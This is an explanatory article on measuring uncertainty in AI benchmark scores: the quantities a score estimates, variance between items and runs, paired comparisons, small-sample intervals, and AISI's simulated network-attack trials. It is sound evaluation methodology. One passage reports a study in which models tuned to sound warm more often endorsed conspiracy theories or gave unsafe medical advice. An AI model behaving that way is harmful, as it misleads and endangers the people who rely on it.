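# Uncertainty and model simplicity in measuring what frontier AI systems can do

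## What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, for testing what an AI system can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, buyers and regulators consult them, and researchers combine scores from successive years into trend lines. Each question or task is an item. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a request to fix a bug in a large codebase, which may take a system hours. A run is a system's single attempt at an item. Most systems generate answers with some randomness, so two runs at the same item can have different results, and careful evaluators make several runs and average the results.

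Here, "system" means the trained network with its settings and tools, since changing either can change the result. Every test also uses a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits used to run the system on the test items. The harness determines how each question is introduced, how much time and money the system may spend, and which program extracts the answer.

A benchmark usually produces one number, such as 80%. Evaluators who report its uncertainty usually give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions if its assumptions hold. Because the interval depends on those assumptions, an evaluator can calculate it correctly and still miss the quantity a reader cares about.

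A benchmark score can stand for several quantities. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity that a number is meant to estimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). *New Report*, the agency's summary of that paper, distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. Someone who wants to use the system for real work is interested in a third quantity, its success rate on the tasks that actual users bring.

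### The plain average is already a theory

A measurement model is the statistical description that turns test results into a claim about capability. It is tempting to think that an evaluator who simply reports the share of items solved has avoided having one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that such an evaluator has in fact adopted classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and which psychologists use to interpret human examinations. Its central equation is

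φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε random error. Two assumptions come with it. The errors average to zero, and they are unrelated to θ, so that strong candidates are on the whole neither luckier nor unluckier than weak ones. If both hold, a candidate who sits many equivalent forms of the test will have an average score that settles on θ. For a benchmark the same equation applies item by item, φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ, and capability is the average of the θᵢ.

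Every item counts equally in that average, which is a decision about what matters, whether or not anyone made it deliberately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to systems' average scores on many benchmarks, provides an example. If someone arbitrarily splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the procedure gives its questions roughly double the weight, even though the questions and answers are unchanged.

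*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) applies classical test theory to essays and treats an essay's true score as the expected mark over a population of raters. This definition makes the errors average to zero almost automatically, because deviations from an expected value always do, but it also ties the true score θ to a particular population. An AI system's expected score over repeated runs with one wording in one harness describes the system only under that wording and harness. Using the score to predict performance under other wordings, with other settings or for other people requires the substantive assumption that the errors average to zero across all of those too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the term "generalization conditions" for the assumptions that connect a benchmark score to expected performance on unseen data. One condition is that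 the test data are independent of the system, which a developer violates by training on the benchmark's own questions.

### Why the errors of AI systems do not cancel

Jo and Wilson regard the classical assumptions as somewhat reasonable for people, whose slips of attention are more or less random, and as systematically wrong for current AI systems. They propose a longer equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

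Here xᵢ stands for the features of the item as presented to the system, such as its phrasing and structure. The variable h stands for settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and c stands for the context, including any standing instructions before the question. The functions s, r and g are shifts in the expected score. They recur in every run under unchanged conditions, so repetition does not remove them. The dots stand for any further influences that nobody has listed yet.

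The way questions are phrased can bias a benchmark score, and adding more questions may not reduce the bias. In principle, Jo and Wilson explain, making an item involves choosing a question and then choosing one of the many natural ways to ask it. Benchmark authors have reasonable control over the first choice. But they generally write only one version of each question, and the same people or the same pipeline write all of them, so the items share a style. If that style happens to raise a system's chance of success by 4 points on every item, the average score will be 4 points too high whether the benchmark has 1,000 items or 10,000.

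The obvious remedy is to reword each question several times and average over the versions. Jo and Wilson prove that, as the number of versions grows, the estimate for an item converges on θᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the bias of the rewording procedure. That bias is smaller than the original one if the new versions are closer to how people naturally phrase the question. Nobody can observe the distribution of natural phrasings directly, so the choice of rewording procedure is another modelling decision. In their experiments, scores on the original wording differed from scores on the reworded items by up to 15 points in either direction for small open-weight systems, and by less for GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the frontier.

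People often describe AI systems as nonlinear and high-dimensional. Nonlinear behaviour means that a small change to the input can produce a large change in the result, and that the combined effect of two changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems significantly reduced accuracy, and a case where a pop-up advertisement on a website derailed an entire task. High-dimensional means that success depends on many features at once, such as subject, length, language, layout, the order of the answer options and the tools available. Just ten features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, more than a benchmark of 1,000 items can include.

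By this standard the longer equation is also a simplification. Its plus signs imply that a given change of settings moves the score by the same amount whatever the wording and context. An evaluator also can't work out one correction for a benchmark and apply it to every system. On a task about rhyming words, Jo and Wilson found that the original phrasing understated one small system's performance, relative to the reworded versions, and overstated that of two others.

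### Chance, conditions and the choice of description

It helps to keep three sources of error apart, because they respond to different remedies.

Chance error comes from randomness in each run and in which items ended up in the benchmark. Its typical size is the standard error, and more runs or more items reduce it. An ordinary confidence interval describes this error.

Systematic error comes from the test conditions, including the wording, settings, harness, and selection of tasks. Collecting more data under the same conditions does not reduce it. An evaluator can detect it only by changing the conditions or by comparing the results with evidence from outside the test.

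Specification uncertainty is the spread in results across reasonable measurement models fitted to the same data. Zhu (2026) gives an example in *One Capability or Many?*, which tests whether four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Zhu took 96 system configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard and predicted each of the four scores from the other eleven benchmarks, once through a single general factor and once through three factors. With linear prediction methods, the three-factor version's mean squared error on standardised scores was 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better.

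A reader who saw only the first interval, which lies well above zero, would not know that the answer depends on the prediction method. The linear methods predicted the held-out scores more accurately, which is a reason to give them more weight. Specification uncertainty covers only the measurement models that such a comparison does not rule out, so an evaluator who includes every conceivable model will overstate it.

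### The same score under a different mix of tasks

An invented example shows how far a correct interval can lie from the number that somebody needs. A system scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, with a margin of about 2.5 points on either side, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. The benchmark has two halves of 500 items each. The system solves 100% of the first half, which consists of routine requests, and 60% of the second, which is harder. An organisation then adopts the system for work in which 20% of the tasks resemble the first half and 80% resemble the second. The success rate to expect is

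0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

That is 12 points below the published score, nearly five times the margin of error. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval describes chance error around the score for an even mix of the two kinds of task, and the organisation's work is not an even mix. With 100,000 items divided in the same way, the margin would shrink to about a quarter of a point, making the score look far more reliable even though it would be just as wrong for this user.

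This is easy to correct if the evaluator publishes results for the two halves separately. Anyone can then apply their own mix of tasks. If a share w of the tasks is routine, the expected success rate is 60 + 40w per cent, which runs from 60% to 100%. The margin on the figure of 68% is about 3.4 points, wider than the original 2.5, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 500 harder items. Reweighting corrects only for the mix, so it still assumes that routine tasks in the organisation are as easy as routine tasks in the benchmark.

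Uneven profiles like this are common in practice. *L2-Bench* (2026) tests systems on 1,000 tasks in second-language education, with three runs per task, and sorts the tasks into 12 competencies. For all nine systems, two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that performance was uniform across competencies (p < 0.001 on both). These low p-values mean the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though they may be smaller than the 40-point gap in the example. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities in general as "jagged", and conclude that they are difficult to assess with a single metric because they vary across tasks and contexts.

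### Too little detail and too much

In the example, the plain average underfits because it misses a real pattern. A measurement model can also do the opposite and overfit, treating accidents of the data as lasting features. The two-halves benchmark can show both faults, with the added assumption that the system has a 60% chance of success on each harder item in any given run. An evaluator has run each item once and wants to predict the results of the next run, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The measure of accuracy is the average squared error of the predictions.

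| Description of the system | Prediction for the second run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One average | 0.8 for every item | 0.16 |
| Two rates | 1.0 for routine items, 0.6 for harder ones | 0.12 |
| One rate per item | whatever happened in the first run | 0.24 |

The item-by-item description fits the first run perfectly but predicts the second worst of all. A model with enough detail will always closely match the data it was fitted to, so a close match is weak evidence for the model. Statisticians therefore prefer to judge a measurement model by cross-validation, which tests how well it predicts data left out of the fit.

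How much detail is too much depends on where the variation lies. Suppose instead that the 60% came from 300 harder items that the system always solves and 200 that it always fails. The item-by-item description would then predict the second run without error, and the two-rate description would underfit. But the item-by-item description still couldn't predict the result for an item outside the benchmark.

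An assumption about the shape of a relationship can also narrow an interval, because it lets distant data inform the estimate. Suppose evaluators sort tasks into five groups by length, with lengths increasing by the same factor from one group to the next, and a system solves 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of them. The middle group has only 10 tasks, and the others have 100 each. From those 10 tasks alone, the estimated success rate at the middle length is 50%, give or take 31 points. The evaluators then fit a logistic curve to all 410 tasks. This S-shaped curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its position and one for its steepness. With the curve, the margin at the middle length falls to about 6 points.

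Around 96% of the statistical information behind that narrower interval comes from tasks of other lengths, so deleting the 10 middle-length tasks would barely change the margin. If success really does follow such a curve, relying on the other tasks is legitimate and can save a good deal of expensive testing. But the middle-length tasks might differ in kind. If they were the only ones that required a web browser, and the system handled browsers badly, the fitted curve would miss the dip in performance and the interval would stay narrow.

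A narrow interval is not suspect just because it comes from an elaborate measurement model, and a simple method is not necessarily more cautious. NIST compared methods on results from 22 AI systems. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, a measurement model with explicit terms for the questions gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from averaging, but with narrower intervals. This gain depends on the model being well specified, though NIST notes that the approach also offers some ways to check its assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest calculation gave wider intervals than necessary.

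### What evaluators report, and what happens in use

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts coded each paper for how it defined, sampled and scored what it set out to measure. Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

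Estimates of generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy usually treat the items as a random sample from a wider population. Yet only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling even in part, and another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In most cases, then, an interval for the wider population would rest on an assumption that the benchmark's design does little to support.

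These percentages come from papers published from 2018 to 2024, so they don't cover later practice. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some influential ones. Coding the papers took judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The 16.0% figure could easily be off by some percentage points, but reporting uncertainty would be common practice only if the reviewers had misread a great many papers.

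Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. One study they cite compared language models before and after developers tuned them to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar. A smaller standard error on those scores would not have revealed the difference, because the benchmarks did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

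Bengio and colleagues mostly describe tests that overstate what a system can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks err in both directions. They overstate capability because developers can optimise for any task defined precisely enough to grade automatically, and because test questions leak into training data. They understate it when a system that could do the work fails over something incidental, such as a usage limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out), or when the evaluators' budget is too small to bring out the system's best performance. In the paper's own trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone application and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. The trial cost about $1,000, which is too expensive to repeat across hundreds of items,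 and a single success reveals little about how often the agent would succeed. The trial does rule out correcting for overstatement by subtracting a fixed amount from every benchmark score, since the scores for some tasks would need to be raised instead.

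## Putting error bars on a score and on a difference between two systems

An evaluator must first decide whether the error bar is for benchmark accuracy (the expected score on these items) or generalized accuracy (the expected score on the population the items came from). The same average score estimates both, but the standard errors can differ by a factor of three or more. According to NIST, the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the error bar should usually account for the selection of questions, because most people who read a benchmark score care about an underlying ability rather than the questions themselves. Wang makes exceptions for a driving-theory test with published questions, which a learner can memorise, and for important open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem.

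### Variation between items and between runs

Suppose that a benchmark has n items and a system makes K runs at each. Every item has its own long-run success rate for that system. The between-item variance measures how much those rates differ from one another, and the within-item variance measures how much the results of single runs scatter around the rate for their item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this old statistical distinction to language models at a time when few developers published error bars at all. For generalized accuracy, the variance of the average score is

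between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of items, so differences between items add no error and only the within-item term of the variance remains. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

A system tested on 198 items might have a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. These variances fit a score of 80%, because when every run scores 0 or 1 they add up to p(1 − p), where p is the score, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

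| Runs per item | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 8 | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Unlimited | 2.2 points | 0 |

Running each item eight times reduces the standard error for benchmark accuracy by nearly two thirds, but reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy by less than a fifth. Using the same 1,584 runs on 1,584 different items would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy to 1.0 point, though writing that many items may not be feasible.

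The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the item results by √n. This is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which is why NIST found the simplest intervals too wide for the latter. In the example, with one run per item, it gives a standard error of 2.8 points, when the correct value for benchmark accuracy is 1.7. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

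With several runs per item, the evaluator should first average the runs for each item. The standard deviation of those n averages, divided by √n, is the standard error for generalized accuracy, and it includes both terms of the formula. Pooling all 1,584 results and treating them as independent gives the wrong standard error for both quantities. In the example it gives 1.0 point, the figure for 1,584 different items, while the correct values are 2.3 and 0.6.

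Separating the variance in benchmark accuracy between items from the variance between runs on the same item requires at least two runs per item, since a single run gives no information about how much the next would differ. When K, the number of runs per item, is small, the variance of the item averages overstates the between-item variance. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, so that the true between-item variance is zero. After two runs per item, a quarter of the items will average 0, half will average 0.5 and a quarter will average 1. Those averages have a variance of 0.125, all from the randomness of the runs. To get back to zero, the evaluator has to subtract the within-item variance divided by K, here 0.25/2. Adding items does not remove this error. Wang estimated the between-item variance of the difference between two systems using five runs per item on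 MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled items.

### What repeated runs can and cannot establish

Some evaluators have estimated uncertainty only from repeated runs. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave six systems two sets of questions about compass directions, up to 30 times. They calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the average score should fall if someone repeated the experiment. On the larger set, which had 5,760 questions, four or fewer repeats were usually enough to make this range narrower than 1 point.

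That precision applies to asking the same questions again. On the smaller set of 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's interface and 84.0% through OpenAI's over 90 repeats each, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). A 0.7-point gap on 100 questions is detectable only because the questions are the same each time. The gap is good evidence that the two services behaved differently on this set, which matters for reproducing a result, but it might not appear on 100 new questions.

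The same paper recommends setting the temperature to zero with a fixed random seed to reduce variation, although some systems' answers still varied from run to run. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero for this purpose. If success rates on true/false items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the system always gives its likelier answer, so a rate of 70% becomes 100% and a rate of 30% becomes 0%. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance to 1/4, which more runs cannot reduce.

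Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. In the experiment by Blackwell and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 55% to 59% on the larger set. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with Miller's argument. Most of the variation was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and within items at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Testing at temperature zero makes sense when people will use the system at that setting. But it does little to narrow the error bar on generalized accuracy, because it mostly converts within-item variance into between-item variance, which averaging repeated answers to the same item cannot reduce.

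### Items that come in groups

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that items are drawn independently from their population. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage of text, or one question translated into ten languages. A system that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about different passages.

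Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, allow for this. With sᵢ for the score on item i and s̄ for the average score, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When all groups have m items and any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the effect is roughly to multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For a score of 80% on 200 items in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is √3 and the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. The 200 items are worth about 67 independent ones.

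Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's systems. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction, because they can't guess its size from the test's design alone. Choosing how to group the questions also takes judgement, because coding tasks, for example, may share a repository, a template and an author.

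None of this affects benchmark accuracy, where the passages and questions are both fixed. The exception is a fault that affects many runs at once, such as an hour-long server failure, because the runs are then no longer independent.

### Two systems on the same items

Most scores matter in comparison with other scores. Suppose system A solves 158 of 198 items and system B solves 150 of the same 198, or 80% and 76%. If the two systems had sat different tests, the standard error of the difference would be

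√((0.160 + 0.182) / 198) = 4.2 points

Here 0.160 and 0.182 are the variances p(1 − p) for the two scores. But because both systems faced the same items, an item that is hard for A is usually hard for B as well, and a test that happens to contain many hard items lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two systems on each item and so cancels much of this shared variation. In terms of the standard errors of the separate scores, its standard error is

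√(SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

With a correlation ρ of 0.6 between the two systems' results, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the 4-point gap is still not statistically significant.

A correlation of about 0.6 between the item-by-item results of systems A and B corresponds to 140 items that both solve, 30 that neither solves, 18 that only A solves and 10 that only B solves. Only the 28 items on which they disagree are evidence about which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time. The normal approximation gives 13%, from a z-score of (18 − 10)/√28 = 1.5. Wang shows that this sign test, the bootstrap and the variance formula all give the same answer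 when there are many disagreements.

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which ignores the pairing. With 400 items and the same rates and correlation, A's interval would be 76.1% to 83.9% and B's 71.8% to 80.2%. These intervals overlap by 4 points, yet the paired difference would be significant (p about 0.03).

Running each item several times reduces the standard error of a paired difference far more than that of a single score. Pairing removes most of the between-item variation, so most of the remaining noise is variation between runs, which averaging can reduce. If both systems in the example have a within-item variance of 0.06, eight runs per item cut the standard error of the difference from 2.6 to 1.3 points. A gap that stayed at 4 points would then be clearly significant.

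Wang checked the pattern on more than 100,000 pairs of systems and found that run-to-run noise in paired differences usually exceeds item-selection noise. For two systems that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a difference has to reach about 11 points to count as significant without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone lowers that to about 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. For published results with one run per item and no item-level data, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the paired difference is roughly that of one score. In the example, those are 2.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The rule comes from tests of correctness, and it can fail near chance level on multiple-choice questions.

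This much averaging can make a trivial difference significant, and it can favour the wrong system for a particular use. Wang gives two examples. In the first, one system is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time, but both approach 100% if the user takes a majority vote over many runs. In the second, one system always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, while another has a 10% chance on each problem. Their averages are 50% and 10%, but a user who can check answers automatically and keep trying will eventually solve every problem with the second system. For that user, the quantity to estimate is the chance of at least one success in many runs.

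### Several benchmarks, many systems

Miller uses two invented systems to show how paired analysis can change the interpretation of a typical table of results. The first leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark (standard error 0.7). The second leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval (standard error 2.1) and by 2.7 points on MGSM (standard error 1.7, after clustering). A count of wins would favour the second system, but Miller points out that only the mathematics result is significant, and suggests that a careful analyst would tend to favour the first.

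That slightly overstates the case, because two results that each fall short of significance can be significant when combined. When each benchmark deserves equal weight, Wang recommends adding the z-scores from the different benchmarks and dividing by the square root of their number. Here that gives (3.6 − 1.5 − 1.6)/√3, or about 0.3, which is no evidence of an overall difference. The table supports only the conclusion that one system is better at the mathematics benchmark, and the overall order remains unknown.

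Comparing every pair of systems in a ranking raises the chance of a false positive. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, a 5% test would find a significant difference in 1.8 pairs on average. Chandrahas (2026) introduced *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, and reanalysed a published table of nine systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The analysis used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One of these was a 0.8-point gap at the top of the table, for which an uncorrected test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

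Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the item-level results were not public. A paired test would probably have found fewer doubtful gaps between systems, though clustering by subject might have increased the number. No test could correct for differences in the harnesses the systems ran under.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. The evaluator can work it out before spending anything. For a paired comparison with n items, Miller gives

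n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the between-item variance of the difference, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the within-item variances, and K(A) and K(B) are the numbers of runs per item. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. In Miller's example with ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 items. Another of his examples has 198 items and noisy runs, and there ten runs per item instead of one bring the smallest detectable difference down from about 13 points to about 7.5.

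For systems A and B above, the formula gives about 670 items with one run each, or about 160 items with eight runs each. The second plan needs about a quarter as many items but nearly twice as many runs in total. It can be a good choice when experts write the items by hand, but a poor one when each run takes hours.

With 198 items and one run each, the chance of detecting a true 4-point lead is only about one in three. A non-significant result is therefore likely even if A really is better, and it is not evidence that the systems are equal. Low power also inflates the leads that do reach significance, because an observed gap must be at least 5.2 points to be significant. Any significant lead for A will therefore overstate a true lead of 4 points.

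### Small samples and perfect scores

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The approximation can be poor when a benchmark has few items, and small benchmarks are common because good items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a collection of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to make.

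They simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in total. With 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. With fewer items, they missed it more often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times and recomputing the average, also missed it too often.

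The 95% normal interval falls short of its stated coverage mainly when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. With 100 items, it covers a true rate of 50% about 94% of the time, but it covers a true rate of 98% only about 87% of the time. The main reason is that 13% of tests at the 98% rate produce a perfect score, for which the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacements that standard software already includes. The Wilson interval is an adjusted approximation that never has zero width and never extends below 0 or above 100%. The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval contains every success rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. It is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually somewhat too wide. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible success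 rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, S successes in N items give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

For tests with grouped items, or with two systems on the same items, only the Bayesian methods had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Even clustered standard errors gave coverage that was too low in small samples. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because the simulation drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the simplest of them assumes. In other simulations with mismatched priors, their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal intervals.

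The choice of interval method matters little when a test is large and the score is not close to 0% or 100%. For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the Wilson interval differs from the normal one by about a tenth of a point at each end. Ignoring groups of related items in a test of that size can cause a much larger error in the interval.

It matters a great deal when a system never succeeds, which is often the reassuring outcome in a test for dangerous abilities. Zero successes in 30 runs give a normal interval from 0% to 0%. The exact calculation looks for the success rate p at which 30 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

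(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 9.5%

If a system fails all of 30 independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 9.5%. A system that succeeds in one of every eleven attempts on average would still fail all 30 about 6% of the time. To bring the bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a success. These bounds assume that the runs are independent. Thirty runs made up of three attempts at each of ten tasks do not support the same bound for new tasks of that kind, because three failures at one task may have a single cause.

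### Ten attempts at one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier systems, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint of this Anthropic system, meaning a version saved during development, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first system to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

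Three successes in ten attempts for the early checkpoint and six in ten for the later one suggest an improvement but don't establish one. The exact 95% intervals for the success rates are about 7% to 65% for the early checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, which is the probability that randomly dividing the nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts would produce a split at least this uneven. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, so their Bayesian method is a useful second check. If all success rates are treated as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the later checkpoint has the higher rate is about 90%, though a 95% interval for the difference still includes zero.

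The later checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early one never finished it. This result is no more decisive by itself. Even if the early checkpoint had failed ten times out of ten, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.21. But both results favor the later checkpoint, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to distinguish true success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power, and each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Three successes in ten attempts are enough, though, to prove that the system can finish this attack, whatever its exact success rate.

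All these intervals describe benchmark accuracy on a single item. An interval for generalized accuracy would have to include the variance between networks, which can't be estimated from ten attempts at one network. The exact interval from 26% to 88% is therefore not a range for the later checkpoint's success rate on corporate networks in general. AISI warns that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools that real ones often have, and none of these intervals accounts for that difference.

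### Signs of a wrong error bar

Readers can catch many mistakes in published standard errors with a simple calculation. For pass-or-fail items with one run each, the standard error for generalized accuracy should be close to √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 points for a score of 50% on 100 independent items. Repeated runs can lower it, but they can't remove the part that comes from differences between items. A published standard error of 1 point on such a benchmark is almost certainly for benchmark accuracy or comes from pooling all the runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs.

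Another warning sign is an error bar calculated from the spread of a few overall scores. In Wang's illustration with 100 items and five runs, the variance estimated from the five overall scores has a typical error of about 70% of its true value, while an estimate from the item-level results of the same runs is off by about 3%. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, because three scores estimate their spread so imprecisely.

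Error bars computed only from the score and the number of items may be wrong when a benchmark has grouped items or partial credit. Miller found both problems in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 systems, which was unusual at the time for including error bars. The report's formula was meant for pass-or-fail results, so the error bars were too wide where answers could earn partial credit, and they were probably too narrow on reading tests with several questions per passage.

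The caption may also fail to explain what the bar represents. Standard deviations, standard errors, 95% intervals and full ranges all look alike on a chart. AISI shades the range from the worst attempt to the best on its chart of steps completed, and labels it as such. A reader who mistook the shading for a confidence interval would misjudge the effect of adding attempts, because a confidence interval tends to narrow with more attempts, while the range can only stay the same or widen.

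## Variation from prompts, tools, graders and scoring rules

More items and runs do not remove an error that every item shares, such as the effect of a confusing instruction at the top of each question. Suppose that an evaluator picks one prompt at random from many reasonable ones, and that the choice shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points. With C prompts and an average over them, the standard error is

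√(variance between prompts / C + chance variance)

where the chance variance is the square of the standard error from items and runs. For a score of 80% on 200 items with one prompt, this gives 4.1 points, while the usual calculation gives 2.8. Raising the number of items to 20,000 brings the figure down only to 3.0. Five prompts on the original 200 items do nearly as well, at 3.1.

The formula works for harnesses and graders too. An evaluator who has tried only one prompt can't estimate the variance between prompts.

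Part of a shared error cancels when an evaluator compares two systems. If a prompt lowers both scores by 3 points, the difference between them stays the same. The rest of the error depends on the pairing of prompt and system, and it can be large.

An evaluator can treat a test condition in three ways. The first is to hold it fixed and describe it, in which case the score applies only to that condition. The second is to sample several versions and include the variance between them in the score's uncertainty, so that the score applies to the whole range of versions. The third is to report a separate result for each version, which is best when readers can choose the version themselves or when different versions answer different questions.

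### Wording

Sampling suits prompt wording because evaluators can't control how people phrase their requests. Jo and Wilson found that rewording prompts shifted small systems' scores by up to 15 points. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran each task five times in its original wording and in five paraphrases. They then repeated the tasks with simulated tool failures, and again with altered data formats.

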